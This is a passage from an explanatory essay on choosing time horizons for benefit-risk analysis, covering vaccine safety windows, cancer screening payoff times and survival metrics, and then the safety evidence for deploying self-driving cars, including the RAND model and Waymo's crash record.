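The one-week window gives the highest relative risk but misses more than a quarter of the harm, partly because the late case counts toward the normal rate. The six-week window captures all four extra cases but includes so many ordinary ones that the result could easily be due to chance. For RotaTeq, the 21-day window also gave a lower relative risk than the 7-day window (4.2 against 9.1) but a higher absolute one (1.5 extra cases per 100,000 against 1.1). Yih and colleagues calculate that if all the harm fell in the first week, a relative risk of 9.1 would shrink to 3.7 over 21 days and 2.3 over 42. The RotaTeq trial reported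 a relative risk of 1.6 over 42 days, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so its result is compatible with theirs.

When the right window is unknown, researchers can use the data to choose one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying optimal risk windows for self-controlled case series studies of vaccine safety*, try windows of different lengths and look for the highest relative risk. In the invented example, this rule alone would choose one week, because the risk is greatest then. They add a second check that helps avoid this mistake. Once a window covers all the harm, the relative risk changes in a straight line with 1 divided by the window's length. In the example, it equals 1 + 4/L for windows of L weeks, from two weeks upward. This formula gives 5 for a one-week window, but the actual figure is 3.7, so one week is too short.

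Searching many windows makes it easier to mistake a chance cluster for a real effect. Yih and colleagues corrected for this with a scan statistic, which tested all 203 windows that began on days 1–14 and ended by day 21. The strongest cluster after the first dose of RotaTeq was on days 3–7, the same days as with RotaShield. Even after the correction, chance alone would produce a cluster this strong less than 1% of the time. The agreement between the two vaccines is more convincing than the p-value or the 5 cases in the cluster.

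Researchers can also estimate how the risk changes from day to day instead of choosing a single fixed window. *ConvSCCS* (2017) does this for studies of many drugs at once, where testing every combination of windows is impractical. With five possible windows for each of ten drugs, researchers would have to fit almost ten million models.

The choice of time window often depends on who does the analysis. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, vaccine companies met to agree on windows for certain possible side effects. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* reports that companies and regulators still used quite different windows, and may have over- or underestimated some risks as a result. Repeating each analysis with short and long windows, as one manufacturer did, at least shows when the conclusion depends on the window.

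### Rarity and latency

Studying more people makes it easier to find a rare harm, but does nothing to speed up one that takes years to appear. Let F be the share of all eventual harms that appear within the observation window. If none has appeared among n people, the rule of three limits the total risk to about

3 / (n × F).

With 30,000 people and a harm that always appears within the window, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If only 1% of cases appear that soon, the limit is 1 in 100. If none do, the study sets no limit, however many people take part. Person-years can hide this problem. A hundred thousand people followed for one year provide as many person-years as ten thousand followed for ten, but they provide no information about harms that appear after the first year.

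The oral polio vaccine caused one case of paralysis per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses. By the rule of three, 2.3 to 3.6 million doses give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The United States has about four million births a year, so a national program could give enough first doses within a year. The excess hospital admissions from Dengvaxia were delayed, coming mainly after the trials' two years of active follow-up. Enrolling ten times as many children would only have made the results for those two years more precise.

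A long delay also makes a harm harder to trace to its cause. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* considers the short-window self-controlled design ideal for sudden illnesses that soon pass, but less suitable for those that do not resolve quickly and clearly. The committee in the National Academies' study judged that the monitoring systems of 1999 would have quickly caught a serious harm that occurred at five times its normal rate. It saw "virtually zero" chance that they would have detected a harm that appeared many years after vaccination and linked it to RotaShield.

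Researchers can sometimes get an earlier warning from blood tests or from experience with similar, older products. They then have to assume that the test results or the experience with older products predicts the harm.

### Waiting, staged release and monitoring

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. Suppose a product would bring a country 100 units of benefit a year, but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would cause 600 units of harm a year. Its expected net benefit is 40 units a year, so releasing it is better than never using it. If officials knew whether the defect existed, they would use the product only if it was sound, for an expected net benefit of 90 units a year. The difference, 50 units a year, is the value of that information.

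The table compares five policies over ten years. It assumes that one year of study or use would reveal the defect, and that the harm stops when people stop using the product.

| Policy | Net benefit if the defect would cause 600 units a year | If it would cause 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release and never review | +400 | −500 |
| Wait a year for a study, then decide | +810 | +810 |
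| Release to 10% for a year, then decide | +814 | +805 |
| Release to everyone with monitoring, then decide | +850 | +760 |

With the milder defect, release with monitoring is best because the first year of use has a positive expected value and also supplies the information. With the worse defect, the first year of general use has an expected loss of 50 units, so it is better to learn from fewer people. Waiting is slightly better only if a study elsewhere provides the answer at no cost. If the defect shows up only in use, officials learn nothing by waiting, and a small first stage is the best policy. By the rule of three, that stage must still be large enough for a year without injuries to be meaningful evidence of safety.

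When RotaShield was suspended in July 1999, CDC expected more data within months, and in most of the United States the rotavirus season was still four to six months away. Waiting for the data would leave few babies unprotected during the season, provided that they could catch up on missed doses before winter.

Permanent withdrawal led to much greater losses. The National Academies' committee used evidence from 1999 to estimate the yearly effects of a mature vaccination program in the United States.

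| | Vaccine stays on the market | Vaccine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 15 (5.5 caused by the vaccine) | 30 |
| Severe cases | 18,300 (420 caused by the vaccine) | 55,000 |

On these figures, the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes unless it gives intussusception to more than about 1 baby in 1,900. Even CDC's original estimate was lower than that, so a more exact figure could not have changed a verdict based on deaths. But the threshold depends on how many children rotavirus kills. CDC put American deaths at 20 a year, which lowers the threshold to about 1 in 2,900, within the range of the original estimate. At that threshold, the later studies could have affected the verdict, and their results favored keeping the vaccine.

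American babies had no rotavirus vaccine until February 2006, more than six years later. At the committee's rates, vaccination would have prevented roughly 90 deaths and 230,000 hospital admissions during the gap, although the true loss was smaller because vaccination would have taken years to become as common as those rates assume. The loss abroad may have been far greater. Peter and Myers put worldwide rotavirus deaths at 452,000 a year, so a vaccine that prevented 1% of them would have saved about 4,500 children annually. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* describes the American decision's effect on other countries as foreseen but unintended.

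The committee thought its figures alone could justify keeping RotaShield, but it left out public trust. If keeping the vaccine had made parents refuse others, and 15 more children a year had died as a result, keeping it would no longer have reduced total deaths. That is possible in a country where rotavirus kills few children, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the vaccine where the disease kills many.

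Monitoring worked for RotaShield because the harm came within days. Suppose a vaccine given to 3 million babies a year injures 1 in 1,000 of them three years later. By the time the first injuries appear, 9 million babies will have had it, and about 9,000 of them will be injured. Starting with 100,000 babies a year would limit the injuries to about 300 and still reveal the problem, but 8.7 million babies would go without the vaccine in the meantime. If officials think there is a 10% chance that such a defect exists, the expected harm is 1 injury per 10,000 babies, and immediate general use is better on average if the vaccine prevents more than 1 equally severe illness per 10,000 babies. The case for a small start is stronger than this average suggests, because one hidden defect could injure thousands of children before anyone could stop it.

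## Methods for choosing the horizon

An analysis that stops after two years will omit a harm that takes three years to appear, so analysts need a good reason for stopping where they do. Besides discounting and the peak-risk rule, which matter mainly for the distant future, they have five main ways to choose the horizon.

### Counting every important difference

Health economists usually start from the rule that the horizon should be long enough to capture all meaningful differences between the options. Death and lasting disability affect the rest of a person's life, so the rule often leads to a lifetime horizon. Ghana's official guide, *Standards for the conduct and reporting of health technology assessments*, recommends a lifetime horizon for both costs and outcomes. Analysts may use a shorter one for a condition such as a brief infection, if the options are unlikely to differ in mortality,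 but they have to justify it and estimate the bias it introduces.

*Dealing with Time in Health Economic Evaluation* (O'Mahony, Newall and van Rosmalen, 2015) distinguishes three periods that are easy to confuse. The intervention duration is how long one person receives the intervention. The implementation period is how long the program runs for everyone in the model. The analytic horizon is another name for the time horizon. In the paper's example, a program starts in 2015, runs for five years and offers a three-year course to people from the age of 70. The analysis continues until 2029, when the youngest recipients reach the end of their expected lives. An analysis that stopped in 2020 would count the program's spending on its latest recipients but hardly any of their benefit.

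Guidelines on cholesterol-lowering statins commonly use a ten-year horizon, and *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* uses ten years for that reason. This convention favors treating older people, who are more likely to have a heart attack soon. A pooled analysis cited in *Would treatment decisions about secondary prevention of CVD* found that 45-year-olds with at least two risk factors lose an average of 14 years free of cardiovascular disease, compared with 4 years for 75-year-olds, even though the younger group's ten-year risk is low. The paper also reports a model of a newer cholesterol drug for people who already had heart disease, in which choosing patients by lifetime benefit produced more health and better value for money than choosing them by the reduction in their ten-year risk. Such lifetime estimates assume that a drug keeps working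 for decades, far longer than trials last.

A lifetime horizon is unnecessary if a shorter one gives the same verdict. Yang and colleagues describe a Canadian model of the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis but can kill babies born with a severe immune deficiency. The model's main result was how common the deficiency must be before the vaccine does more harm than good. The model followed children only to age 14. Protection lasts perhaps 10 to 15 years, and a longer horizon would not have changed the main result.

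The rule requires analysts to know which differences matter before they can tell how long to look for them. Vaccine models also have no natural end, because vaccinating one generation changes the next generation's exposure to infection. According to O'Mahony and colleagues, modelers usually stop once infection rates settle or the cost-effectiveness ratio barely changes, and simulating 100 years of vaccination is not uncommon. But the ratio reflects only the effects in the model, so it would look stable even if the vaccine had an unknown harm that began after 20 years.

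### What happens when analysts lengthen the horizon

Most American cost-effectiveness analysts use fairly long horizons. *The influence of time horizon on results of cost-effectiveness analyses* (2017), a review from Tufts Medical Center, covers 782 American studies from 2005 to 2014 that took a health-care payer's viewpoint. The horizon was more than five years in 71% of them and five years or less in 25%. Where studies compared several horizons, a longer one made the intervention appear more cost-effective in 19 cases and less cost-effective in 4.

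The review measured cost per unit of health, and a one-time cost acts like an early harm. Its results therefore don't support the conclusion that a longer horizon will usually favor an intervention with a rare, delayed harm.

The models also included only known harms. A harm that takes ten years to appear is unlikely to have shown up in the trials behind a model, so extending the model's horizon adds years of benefit without adding that harm. A model of Dengvaxia based on its first two years of data would probably have been a twentieth favorable case.

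The 23 comparisons may also be a biased sample, since they come from analysts who chose to report more than one horizon. Eight drug companies funded the review, and long horizons tend to favor the kind of product they sell, although the Tufts researchers kept full control of the work. The researchers' advice to use horizons long enough to capture all consequences still seems right, and it applies to harms as much as to benefits.

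### How long the effect lasts

Another method is to count outcomes for as long as the intervention works. The FDA used this reasoning to choose a six-month window for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. This method is simple to apply when everyone starts at once. If new people join every year, the horizon must be longer than the effect lasts, or the analysis will cut off the benefit to those who join late.

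A Dutch study of two pneumococcal vaccines, which protect against a common cause of pneumonia, shows how much the choice of horizon can matter. In *Impact and cost-effectiveness of different vaccination strategies*, Thorrington, van Rossum and colleagues (2018) assumed that protection from PPV23 fades to nothing over 5 years, while protection from PCV13 stays constant for 4 years and then fades to nothing by year 15. They chose a ten-year horizon because the circulating strains change and companies keep developing new vaccines. One strategy was to vaccinate each year's 60-year-olds, so people vaccinated in the tenth year had only one year of protection counted. Under this strategy, if we ignore deaths and discounting, the ten-year horizon counts 88% of PPV23's total protection but only 54% of PCV13's.

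The horizon therefore favored the shorter-lived vaccine, though it did not determine the ranking. PCV13 cost €73 a dose and PPV23 cost €21. For 60-year-olds, the ten-year cost per QALY was about €67,000 with PCV13 and €14,000 with PPV23. Counting all the protection would lower these to roughly €33,000 and €12,000. Thorrington and colleagues also tried horizons of 5, 15 and 50 years and an unlimited horizon, and PPV23 was the better choice for older people in every scenario.

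A treatment's effects don't always start and stop when the treatment does. *Benefit-harm analysis and charts for individualized and preference-sensitive prevention* notes that aspirin may bring no benefit for at least the first three years, and that long-term users may keep some benefit for several years after they stop. When a product is new, nobody knows how long its effect will last. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of Vaccination Against COVID‐19* (Newbern, Wildisen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 assessments. Some counted protection for as little as 28 days and one for as long as eight months, while 17 did not report a duration.

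The horizon should run until the last important effect, good or bad, has ended. The most serious problem with a shorter horizon is that it can miss a harm that outlasts the benefit, as Dengvaxia's did in children who had never had dengue.

### Until the decision can be revisited

A patient who can stop taking a drug next year doesn't need to decide today whether to take it in year ten. Similarly, factory managers deciding how much to produce this month can leave decisions about later months until later. Operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, has a precise rule for how far ahead the managers need to look.

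Bardhan, Dawande and colleagues (2013), in *Forecast and rolling horizons under demand substitution and production changeovers*, explain that information about later periods generally has less and less influence on the best decision now. The point at which that influence falls to zero, if there is one, is called a forecast horizon, and the manager can ignore everything beyond it. A solution horizon is a weaker guarantee that looking further ahead won't change the best present decision, provided that the forecast for later periods is correct. Managers can look for either by lengthening the horizon one period at a time until the present decision stops changing.

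Planners often use a rolling horizon. They plan several periods ahead but carry out only the first period's decision, then drop that period, add a new one at the end and plan again. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* classifies over 200 papers on these methods, most of them about inventory, production, capacity, warehousing or machine replacement. For a standard batch-sizing problem, *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* reports that the shortest forecast horizon usually covers only a few orders.

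The natalizumab example shows how the rule works for a patient. The drug did net good in each of the first two years and net harm in each of the next three. Suppose that stopping it may also cause a relapse in the following year, with an average harm of 1.5 units, where one unit is a 1-in-1,000 risk of the brain infection PML.

| Horizon | Best plan if stopping is free | Best plan if stopping costs 1.5 units |
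|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Start (+0.94) | Start (+0.94) |
| 2 years | Start (+1.27) | Start (+1.27) |
| 3 years | Start, stop after year 2 (+1.27) | Start and continue (+0.43) |
| 4 years | Start, stop after year 2 (+1.27) | Do not start (0) |
| 5 years | Start, stop after year 2 (+1.27) | Do not start (0) |

If stopping has no drawbacks, a one-year horizon is enough to show that the patient should start. If stopping has serious drawbacks, starting looks right at one, two and three years but wrong at four and five. In that case, a doctor who settled on a three-year horizon because the answer had not changed would have given bad advice. The doctor also needs a reason to think that a longer horizon would not change the answer, and such a reason is hard to find when the harm is rare and delayed.

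A benefit-risk analysis can safely end at a review date only if the patient can still undo the decision then. It should include any effects that would already be unavoidable by the review, however late they appear.

### Payoff time and life expectancy

*A Framework for Tailoring Clinical Guidelines to Comorbidity* (Braithwaite, Concato and colleagues) defines a guideline's payoff time as the minimum time until its cumulative benefits exceed its cumulative harms. When the harm comes first, this is the same as the break-even time. If the payoff time is longer than a patient can expect to live, given their other illnesses, the guideline is unlikely to help them.

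The payoff time method has been applied to colorectal cancer screening. A colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, can cause an injury now and prevent a cancer death years later. Medical Xpress (2007) reports payoff times of up to 5 years for 50-year-old men with HIV and up to 2.9 years for 60-year-old women with heart failure. Patients with severe heart failure can expect to live less than 2.9 years, so screening is likely to do them more harm than good. *The Payoff Time* (Braithwaite, Fiellin and Justice, 2009) later adapted the method to individual patients.

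In *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer*, Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2013) pooled randomized trials to estimate how long screening takes to prevent a given number of cancer deaths. The table gives their estimates in years, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Screening | Time to prevent 1 death per 5,000 people | Time to prevent 1 death per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
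| Mammography for breast cancer | 3.0 (1.1 to 6.3) | 10.7 (4.4 to 21.6) |
| Stool tests for colorectal cancer | 4.8 (2.0 to 9.7) | 10.3 (6.0 to 16.4) |

Serious harms affect roughly 3 to 10 of every 10,000 people screened, so Lee and colleagues judge that preventing 1 death per 1,000 probably outweighs the risks for most patients. They would encourage screening for people with a life expectancy of more than ten years and discourage it for those with less than three to five. For people in between, they think the decision should depend on the patient's preferences.

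The American College of Physicians uses a similar limit, advising doctors to stop colorectal screening in average-risk adults who are over 75 or have a life expectancy of ten years or less, according to MDedge's *ACP*. *Cancer Screening Among Older Adults Above 75 Years of Age*, a Swiss study published in January 2026, still cites ten years as the approximate delay for both cancers.

The ten-year figure for screening is longer than the payoff times for colonoscopy partly because it measures the time to reach a chosen threshold, 1 death prevented per 1,000 people, rather than the time to break even. Researchers choose different thresholds for different treatments. For statins, *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* cites an estimate of 2.5 years to prevent one major cardiovascular event per 100 patients. Comparing this estimate with the ten years for screening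 doesn't show which intervention has the shorter payoff time, because the two figures use different outcomes and thresholds.

Comparing either figure with life expectancy is also a little too strict, because some patients live much longer than average. Suppose screening causes early harm that takes five years of benefit to offset, and the benefit begins after five years. The payoff time is then ten years. But if the patient's risk of death is the same every year, screening is worthwhile on average once life expectancy exceeds about 8.8 years.

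An intervention's harm can also depend on life expectancy. *Impact of patients’ age and comorbidities on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* estimated the chance that a man's cancer would never have caused symptoms in his lifetime. If diagnosis came ten years before symptoms would have appeared, the median chance was 68% for men with a life expectancy of ten years or less and 17% for men with a longer one. A shorter life expectancy therefore reduces the benefit of screening and increases the risk of overdiagnosis.

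Age is a poor substitute for life expectancy. In a simulation summarized in *Should we screen for colorectal cancer in people aged 75 and over?*, complications outweighed the benefits at ages 75–79 for women in poor health, but not until 85–89 for women in average health.

### The window that survival data can support

Most trials end while many patients are still alive, so researchers can rarely measure average survival in full. They can instead use the restricted mean, which is the average survival time up to a set point. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) proposes this measure for designing and analyzing trials. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that the difference in restricted means between two treatments is the average survival time gained up to that point.

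Life-years gained are a more useful measure over long periods than a count of deaths. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* modeled a single examination of the lower bowel. For every 1,000 people screened, the reduction in total deaths peaked at two after 10 to 20 years, but the gain of 41 life-years was permanent.

*Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* recommends a cut-off time that fits the clinical question and leaves enough patients under observation for a stable estimate, ideally one fixed in the study protocol. *Individual patient data network meta-analysis*, which compared treatments for a cancer of the upper throat, used ten years for the main result and five years as a check. The median follow-up was 7.4 years, so the researchers had to extend any survival curve that ended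 before ten years, but they didn't have to extend any for the five-year analysis.

Researchers can also fit a mathematical curve to the data. This reduces random error but introduces bias if the curve has the wrong shape. *Focused Information Criterion for Restricted Mean Survival Times* compares fitted curves with direct estimates by their expected squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose a direct estimate of survival has a standard error of 3 months and no bias, while the fitted curve has a standard error of 2 months and a bias of 2 months. Their expected squared errors are 9 and 8, so the fitted curve is slightly better. If the curve's bias were 3 months, its expected squared error would be 13, and the direct estimate would be better. More patients would reduce the random error but not the bias. There is no direct estimate beyond the end of the data, so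 researchers cannot check the bias there.

A restricted mean may be the wrong measure, because its window depends on how long the trial lasted rather than how long the patients have to live. The operation that broke even in life-years after eight years would show a net loss in a six-year trial, even for patients with decades left to live.

### Extrapolating or leaving effects out

The methods conflict mainly because a long horizon relies on extrapolation, while a short one leaves out later effects. Ending the analysis early, as with the 16-week window for COVID-19 vaccines, also requires an assumption about those effects, usually a less plausible one than a rough forecast.

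A British trial of a single bowel examination illustrates the size of the error. *Long term effects of once-only flexible sigmoidoscopy screening* reports that doctors had to screen 191 people to prevent one cancer diagnosis within 11 years, but only 98 within 17 years. Per 1,000 people screened, that is 5.2 diagnoses prevented by year 11 and 10.2 by year 17. An analyst who stopped at year 11 would have missed about half of the later total. Extending the early trend in a straight line would have predicted 8.1, still too low but much closer.

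Extrapolation worked fairly well there because doctors understood that removing a growth from the bowel prevents a cancer that would have taken years to develop. It would have failed badly for Dengvaxia in children who had not had dengue before. An analyst who assumed that their early protection would continue would have predicted a benefit when the best estimate was a harm.

A useful check is to separate observed net benefit from extrapolated net benefit. Suppose a treatment has caused a net 10 deaths per 10,000 patients by the end of a five-year trial, and a model predicts it will save 40 lives per 10,000 over the next 20 years. The total is a net 30 lives saved, but the favorable verdict depends entirely on the model. The treatment breaks even only if at least a quarter of the predicted benefit occurs.

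If the trial had instead shown 10 lives saved per 10,000, the verdict would be favorable without any extrapolated benefit. The remaining worry would be a late harm, since a delayed effect that killed 1 patient in 1,000 would cancel the gain. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of that size requires following about 3,000 patients long enough for the harm to appear.

A long horizon seems the better default for irreversible decisions, with the extrapolated part shown separately. If people can stop the intervention with little loss, using a shorter horizon and scheduling a review is much less risky.

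### Flattering windows

An analyst who is free to choose the horizon can also pick the one that gives the result they want. The maker of the implant in the earlier example could truthfully report a net benefit at ten years, and a competitor a net harm at one year or twenty-five. It is hard to know how often this happens, because an analyst can try five horizons and publish only one.

Fixing the horizon before seeing the results prevents analysts from searching for one that gives the verdict they want. This works less well when they already know roughly when the benefits and harms occur, because they can then easily choose a favorable horizon in advance. The protocol should therefore state the horizon and the reason for choosing it.

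Under BRIVAC, a 22-item checklist for reporting benefit-risk models of vaccines, authors should state the time horizon for every benefit and harm and explain why it is appropriate. They can start from a lifetime horizon and use a shorter one if they show that it captures all the relevant outcomes. Other items cover discount rates, whether protection fades, and how the results change under different assumptions.

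Newbern and colleagues found so little consistency among the COVID-19 assessments that they doubted whether the assessors had considered the BRIVAC checklist or similar guidance. Many assessors were working quickly in an emergency, and most of the assessments came from health authorities, so the gaps are not evidence of manipulation. Brighton Collaboration's *Benefit-Risk Assessment Module* is a standard template that researchers can also use at the planning stage, when it is easier to fix the horizon. Researchers can follow either document and still give a weak reason for their horizon, such as that other studies used ten years.

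The best approach is to report net benefit at several horizons, along with the break-even time and its range of uncertainty. Readers can then use the horizon that suits their situation, and they can easily spot one that makes the intervention look good because the less favorable results appear beside it. The analyst still chooses the longest horizon and what to assume beyond the data, so the results should show which figures are extrapolated.

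### Choosing a horizon step by step

An analyst can combine these methods as follows.

1. State the decision and the comparator, and note which effects people could not undo later.
2. List the important benefits and harms, with the time at which each is likely to start and end. Include plausible harms that nobody has yet had time to observe.
3. Set the longest horizon at the point where the last important effect ends. For one person, this is usually the end of life.
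4. Before seeing the results, choose several shorter horizons and the weights for each outcome.
5. Calculate net benefit at every horizon, find the break-even time and mark where the data end.
6. Vary the doubtful assumptions and see which of them change the verdict.
7. Match the horizon to the people affected, and set a date for review.

A 75-year-old who has never had colorectal screening is deciding between regular stool tests and no screening. A positive test leads to a colonoscopy, so false alarms and injuries occur within weeks or months, while the deaths that screening prevents would have occurred years later. The person can stop testing at any time, though this would not undo an injury.

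Lee and colleagues give the benefit in deaths prevented. They report that about 1,000 of every 10,000 people screened have a false alarm and about 3 have a serious complication. Suppose a serious complication is half as bad as a death from cancer. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 people, in units of one cancer death, under two assumptions about how bad a false alarm is.

| Horizon | Deaths prevented | Net benefit if 500 false alarms equal one death | Net benefit if 100 false alarms equal one death |
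|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.8 | −0.7 | −8.7 |
| 10.3 years | 10 | +6.5 | −1.5 |
| 15 years | 23 | +19.5 | +11.5 |
| Break-even time | | about 6 years | about 11 years |

In the bowel examination model mentioned earlier, each cancer death prevented gained 8.2 life-years. At that rate, a false alarm is equivalent to losing six days of life on the milder view and a month on the harsher one.

*Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* puts median life expectancy at about 12 years for a healthy 75-year-old woman and less than 5 years for a frail person with several illnesses. The healthy woman can expect to live past both break-even times, though only just past the later one, so screening is reasonable for her. The frail person will probably reach neither. For someone with eight years to live, the decision depends on how much they would mind a false alarm, so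 the doctor should ask. A rule that stopped all screening at 75 would ignore these differences in life expectancy.

The result is less certain than it appears in the table. At 15 years, the confidence interval for deaths prevented runs from 3 to 42, and at the lower end screening does slight net harm even on the milder view. Repeated tests may also cause more false alarms and injuries than these figures include. If the harms were twice as large, the earlier break-even time would move from about six years to about eight. The trials followed people for 8 to 19 years, so the 15-year figure is based on only some of the trials.

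Before each new test, the patient can review the decision by weighing only that test's risks against its benefits over the years they have left.

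## Self-driving cars: deploying now or waiting

Unlike patients considering a screening test, regulators could not look up how often self-driving cars did harm when they first had to decide whether to let the public ride in them. The potential benefit was large, because more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, mostly through human error. The rare severe harm was a death caused by an error in the self-driving system. Regulators could allow the cars once they seemed slightly safer than human drivers, or hold them back until they were nearly perfect.

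### RAND's model of early and late release

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, compared releasing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 scenarios that differed in how fast the cars improved, how quickly people adopted them, how much more people drove as a result, and whether ordinary cars also became safer.

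Over about 15 years, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Over about 30 years, it did so in all of them, often by more than half a million lives.

In one pair of scenarios, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators require near-perfection, the cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though drivers then adopt them faster. Over a horizon ending in 2040, waiting would save no lives.

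Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened its taxi service in Phoenix to the public in 2020 and has since added other cities. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company, and stated that neither he nor the firms he had worked for influenced the report.

### Without learning, or after a disaster

In the model, the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because their software learns from experience. This assumption was more plausible in 2017 than it is now, since developers can do much of their testing in simulation. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million.

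An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose self-driving cars take over trips on which human drivers would kill 10,000 people a year. The cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily, becoming 90% safer after 15 years if the public uses them. Without public use, they reach 90% either in the same time or, as in RAND's pair of scenarios, in 20 years.

| Policy | Lives saved after 15 years | Lives saved after 30 years |
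|---|---|---|
| Release now | 75,000 | 210,000 |
| Wait for 90%, if public use doesn't speed improvement | 0 | 135,000 |
| Wait for 90%, if it does | 0 | 90,000 |

Learning from public use accounts for 45,000 of the 120,000-life difference between the first policy and the last. The other 75,000 are people whom slightly safer cars would have saved during the wait. Early release therefore saves more lives even without the learning effect, provided that the cars are safer than human drivers from the start and that releasing them early doesn't damage their later prospects.

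Either condition could fail. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers at first, then improved steadily to 90% safer over 15 years, they would cause about 750 extra deaths in the first 18 months, and the lives they saved would offset those deaths three years after deployment. If they would have improved just as fast without public use, waiting 18 months would avoid those deaths without delaying the later safety gains. More driving could also cancel a small advantage, because a car that is 10% safer per mile causes more deaths overall if people drive more than 11% farther in it. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) also accounts for whether owners can upgrade their cars, which matters because a buyer might otherwise keep an early, less safe version for years.

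The greater danger is probably a disaster that turns the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash could stop the whole industry and cause the largest loss of life of all. Suppose a crash soon after release would end self-driving cars for good, while nearly perfect cars would face no such risk. In RAND's pair of scenarios, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of that crash exceeded about 47%. In the invented example, that threshold after 30 years is 57% with the learning effect and 36% without it. A temporary halt would do much less damage, and if it lasted until 2040, the result would be about the same as waiting.

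So far, backlashes seem to stop individual companies more than the industry. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programs shut down, yet Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but a disaster at the largest operator might have a different effect. Kalra concluded that the best threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

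### Why a human-level death rate takes 275 million miles to show

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a car has reached it. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to drive. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the number of miles, n, that the cars must drive without a death for 95% confidence that they are no worse than people. It is about 3 divided by the human rate, or more exactly

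n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

The estimate is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate near the human level to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. The human death rate may also change in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

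### Waymo's 271 million miles

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly that minimum distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets.

| Type of crash | Fewer than the human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 841 | 82% |
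| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |

The last row implies about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 human drivers would have had. These comparisons are statistically significant because the differences are large, whereas Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles was for detecting a 20% improvement in a much rarer outcome.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has not yet driven far enough in these areas for a statistically significant result. Its serious crashes include fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between zero and three, though a few cases lack a police report.

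If there has been even one death, the 275-million-mile formula no longer applies, because it is based on the chance of seeing no deaths. The analyst instead has to calculate how likely a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be to have so few. At the national rate, such a fleet would have about three deaths on average in 271 million miles. It would have none only 5% of the time but one or none 21% of the time, so a record with one death is much weaker evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

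The table shows how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate a human-level rate with 95% confidence. The last column uses a benchmark from a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In that study, human drivers in four of Waymo's urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That figure excludes freeways and counts each vehicle in a fatal crash.

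| Fatal events so far | Miles needed, national death rate | Miles needed, city-street benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's record is too short by the national figure, even if nobody has died. By the city figure, which is closer to Waymo's actual driving, it is long enough with one fatal crash and just too short with two. Neither benchmark accounts for exactly where Waymo's cars go, so the table mainly shows that the answer depends on one or two fatal crashes. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but a car could in principle avoid most ordinary crashes and still make a rare, lethal mistake.

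### The insurers' study and the human benchmark

The IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, checked Waymo's claims with its own method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include many trivial bumps that a human driver would never report, so they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 of 736 incidents, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

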